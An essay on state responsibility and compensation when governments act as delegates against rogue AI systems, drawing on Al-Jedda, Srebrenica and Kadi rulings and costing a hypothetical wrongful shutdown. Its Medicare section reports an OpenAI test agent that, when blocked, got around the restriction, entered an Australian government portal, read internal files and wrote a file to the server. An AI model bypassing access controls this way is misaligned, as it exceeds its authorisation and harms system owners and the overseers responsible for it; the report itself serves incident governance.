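British forces held Hilal Al-Jedda without trial in Basra from October 2004 to December 2007. Britain argued that it had acted for the UN, as KFOR had in Kosovo. It pointed out that the Security Council's resolution on Iraq defined the task more precisely than the one on Kosovo, and required quarterly reports and a review of the mandate.

The Strasbourg court disagreed in *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* in July 2011. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq and set up their command before the Council authorised the force, and the authorisation did not change who gave the orders. The United States reported to the Council, but this did not give the UN control over the troops. UN officials had protested about the use of detention without trial. A British officer had decided to hold Al-Jedda in a prison that only British forces controlled, so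 the court attributed his detention to Britain. It awarded him €25,000 plus legal costs. The judges explained that they award what is fair in all the circumstances and do not apportion fault as a national court would in a damages claim.

The Court said that the UN's role in Iraq had differed from its role in Kosovo. It found that the Council had neither "effective control" nor "ultimate authority", so it did not have to choose between the two tests. Messineo (2012) found the distinction between the two cases problematic and asked whether the Court had in fact overruled its earlier decision.

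If the Security Council authorised Britain to stop a rogue AI system, and the institute in London chose every target, Britain would be responsible under *Al-Jedda*. If the Council instead set up a new international force with its own commander, and Britain lent it engineers, Britain would have a better chance of relying on *Behrami* to avoid responsibility, even if the victims' losses were the same.

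#### What shared attribution would change

Campaigners who intervened in *Al-Jedda* argued that the same conduct can count as the act of an organisation, a state or both. Dutch courts accepted this in a case about Srebrenica. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers made three men leave their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 2013 that the UN's possible responsibility did not rule out that of the Netherlands, which had effective control over the decision. Another group of Srebrenica families had sued the UN and failed because of its immunity, so being able to sue the Netherlands mattered a great deal.

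With shared attribution, victims could claim from whichever responsible party a court can reach, though they could not recover the same loss twice. Britain warned in *Al-Jedda* that holding states responsible would deter them from contributing troops. This concern partly applies to AI incidents too, since a government might refuse to be the delegate if it alone could be sued. The nine governments could address this concern by agreeing beforehand how to divide the cost among themselves.

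France would also be responsible for its part in the mistaken order. In 1993 Ireland impounded a leased aircraft to comply with UN sanctions, and the European Court of Human Rights later accepted that the impoundment was Ireland's act because Irish officials had carried it out on Irish territory. Ireland still won the case, partly because European law had left it no choice. The French authority that makes the institute's orders binding would likewise be acting on French territory, but it would have more freedom to refuse than Ireland had.

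### Kadi: reviewing the measure that carries out the order

In October 2001, a UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every state had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi could not see the evidence or challenge the listing itself in court. The EU's lower court dismissed his challenge to the regulation because reviewing it would have meant indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decision.

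In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It held that it could not review the Security Council's resolution but could review the EU regulation that carried it out. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had given him no way to defend himself, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

If the Council ordered states to disconnect a company's servers and the EU passed a regulation to carry out the order, the company could likewise challenge the regulation. Even if it won, the Council's resolution would still bind the EU's 27 member states, so they would have conflicting legal duties until the Council or the EU changed its decision.

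In 2009, under pressure from cases like Kadi's, the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its sanctions list. Kadi came off the list in 2012. But the first judgment in his favour took almost seven years, and a company whose servers are offline for two days needs a judge to hear its case the same night.

### The Australian Medicare portal

While OpenAI was testing an internal model in June 2026, one of its agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching spending on medicine. When its access to some information was blocked, it found a way around the restriction, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached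 patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The timeline matters more than the damage. The dates from September 10 to 19 come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on November 23.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent entered the portal. It was early on June 19 in eastern Australia. |
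| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of past tests. |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips, 84 days after the breach. |
| September 11 | Staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| September 15 | They confirmed the vulnerability, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach. |
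| September 24 | The government announced it. |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before notifying Australia. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more first, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

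Australian officials were slow too. The email passed through a public inbox, and a weekend went by before staff began to validate it. On September 18, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. He may have wanted time to fix the portal, but his message shows that a victim can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet.

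Parliament could question OpenAI, but it had little power to compel a witness who stayed in the United States. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI also held most of the records of what the agent had done. The first official account in September described the agents' contact with three other government websites as apparently normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

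The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting requirement. The government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Australia would have had trouble making a claim against the United States, because a private company's act counts as its home government's act only if that government directed it or adopted it as its own.

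An AI delegate could cause a similar problem. If the British institute paused the wrong machine, the owner might blame an ordinary fault and never learn that a government had ordered the pause. The mandate should therefore require the institute to notify the owner within hours of discovering the mistake, through a named person who confirms receipt.

### Why nobody may be at fault

On December 4, 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents in a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference held in London that year. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises ideas that found support there, though not necessarily from everyone.

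One finding was that responsibility for AI harm is spread over so many companies that victims cannot tell whom to sue. The developer knows how the model behaves and the business that deploys it sees the effects, but confidentiality clauses often stop each from seeing the other's data. Most legal systems require a victim to prove that a particular party was careless, which may be impossible when several reasonable decisions combine to cause the harm. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in early 2025.

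A mistaken shutdown could leave the same confusion over who is to blame. The developer might supply an old list of stolen keys, the cloud provider might mislabel a machine, and the duty officer might rely on both because she had only ten minutes to decide. The Future Society recommends that governments consider *strict liability*, under which a victim need not prove fault, for serious AI incidents where proving it is impractical. Treaties on nuclear accidents already use strict liability and direct most claims to the plant's operator. The victim can then sue one party, which can settle with the others later.

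The participants also found that many organisations have plans for AI incidents but have never tested them. These organisations may not have worked out which teams depend on one another, and their staff may not remember their training. The Medicare email is a small example. Australia had a round-the-clock security centre and a new AI Safety Institute, but the warning reached neither on the first day. Sending a test warning to the public inbox might have exposed the weakness.

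### Checks from the first hour to the final payment

The nine governments need several checks, because a log kept during the operation can prevent a loss for which a court could only award compensation years later.

| Check and deadline | Evidence it needs | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, while the delegate acts | The signed order, each command with its time, and the record that linked the machine to the agents | An inspector from another signatory, who keeps a second copy |
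| Report to the governments, within a day | The order, its reasons, its effects and any known mistake | Engineers from the other eight governments, who advise their ministers |
| Court review, within 12 hours of a request | Proof that the target was on the list and that the agents were using it | A duty judge with an independent engineer |
| Independent inquiry, within six months | Full logs from the delegate, the developer and the provider, and interviews with staff | A panel with no members from Britain or the developer |
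| Compensation, with a first payment within 30 days | Sales records, repair bills and proof that the shutdown caused the loss | Accountants and a claims tribunal |

Reports are useful only if someone can act on them. In *Behrami*, the duty to report helped persuade the judges that the Council was in control, but the judges in *Al-Jedda* treated similar reports as mere information. The mandate should let any three of the eight governments demand an explanation within hours, and let five of them cancel an order.

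The court would have to accept claims from customers as well as from the cloud provider. The provider received the order but may prefer to stay on good terms with the government, while its customer, the payment company, has a strong reason to object. Some of the American proposals would have a judge review the order before it is issued or soon after, but a judge in Washington could not lift an order that applies to a machine in France. The nine governments should name one court whose decision they will all follow.

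A judge can catch many mistakes without understanding how an AI model works. In the mistyped-address case, she would only have to compare the address in the order with the one in the traffic records. It is much harder to tell whether a strange program on a machine is a dormant copy of the agents. For such questions, she should be able to call an engineer who has no current ties to the institute or the developer, from a list the governments agreed on beforehand.

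Secret evidence makes review slower and less fair. The institute may have found the agents through an intelligence source or an unpatched vulnerability. British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party but normally cannot discuss the material with that party. In its second Kadi judgment, in 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that its judges may examine secret evidence themselves, and that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have enough factual support. The same rule would suit an AI delegate, and the institute should lose the case if it will not show its evidence even to the judge.

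The inquiry should not decide who pays. The Future Society warns that harsh penalties discourage companies from disclosing incidents. They discourage officials in the same way. Aviation inquiries separate safety findings from liability for this reason, as the Dutch Safety Board did after MH17. The claims tribunal can still use the original logs.

### A hypothetical claim: a 48-hour shutdown

In a hypothetical case, state A acts as delegate for ten other states, including state C. Its agency misreads a server log, wrongly concludes that AI agents are running in a data centre in state C, and orders the cloud provider there to shut the centre down for 48 hours. 400 businesses in state B, which is outside the group, depend on the data centre.

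Each business loses $40,000 of profit a day, which makes $32 million over two days. Rebuilding lost data costs another $8 million, bringing the total loss to $40 million. The 2011 articles allow compensation for lost profits only to the extent that the victim can establish them, and reduce it where the victim's own carelessness contributed to the loss. Suppose A's scheme follows the same principles, the businesses can document $30 million of their losses, and the tribunal deducts 10 per cent because some of them kept no backups. The compensation would then be $27 million.

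**Under immunity**, the businesses will probably receive nothing. B's courts cannot normally hear a claim about another state's use of governmental power. Many countries make an exception for death, injury or damage to physical property on their territory, but it does not cover lost profits. The cloud provider obeyed a binding order, and its contracts probably exclude liability for doing so. B's government could take up the claim, but it would have to identify an obligation that A owed to B and broke, and C's consent made the shutdown lawful as far as C was concerned. Even with a good argument, B could not take A to an international court without A's consent. If the businesses spend $1 million on lawyers, they end up $41 million worse off.

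**Under delegate liability**, A agrees in the authorisation to waive its immunity and let foreign businesses sue in its courts. If the businesses must prove carelessness and have an even chance of doing so, their claim is worth $13.5 million on average, or $10.5 million after $3 million in legal costs. The case may take years. Under strict liability, they would receive the full $27 million, with perhaps $1 million in legal costs. But A would pay all the compensation for an operation that also protected ten other states, so it might refuse to act next time or wait too long for certainty.

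**Under a common fund**, each of the eleven states has paid in $4 million, for a total of $44 million. The fund pays half the claim, $13.5 million, within 30 days and the rest once the tribunal has checked the accounts. The businesses do not have to prove fault. To keep A careful, the rules require it to repay 30 per cent of the cost of its own mistakes, or $8.1 million. The remaining $18.9 million is about $1.7 million for each state, including A.

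| Route | What the businesses receive, after legal costs | Who pays the compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing, and they lose $1 million in costs | Nobody |
| Delegate's liability, with proof of fault | $10.5 million on average | State A |
| Delegate's liability, without proof of fault | $26 million | State A |
| Common fund, with $0.5 million in costs | $26.5 million | All eleven states, with a larger share from A |

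Fast court review would be worth almost as much as the fund. If a judge had lifted the order after 12 hours, the businesses would have lost $8 million in profit instead of $32 million.

Compensation without proof of fault has precedents. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object is liable for damage it causes on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. An international fund, financed by levies on companies that receive oil by sea, compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. AI developers and cloud providers could pay a similar levy.

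A fund also needs money before anything goes wrong. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the outbreak killed about 10,000 people. An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The UN then announced a $400 million plan to help Haiti, but it relied on voluntary contributions and raised only a small fraction of the money. Even if fully paid in, a $44 million fund might be far too small. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost America's largest companies an estimated $5.4 billion. The fund would need insurance for such a loss, and a published rule for dividing the money if claims exceeded it.

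The governments must also decide whether to compensate people for losses caused by correct orders. If the agents were on the machines in France, the institute did nothing wrong, but the shopkeepers still lost sales. Article 27 of the 2011 articles leaves open whether an organisation owes compensation when an emergency excuses its act. The fund should pay in these cases too, because the shopkeepers are blameless whether or not the duty officer was right. A shopkeeper who lost $5 would probably not fill in a claim form, so the fund could pay the company to waive its fees until its customers had recovered their losses.
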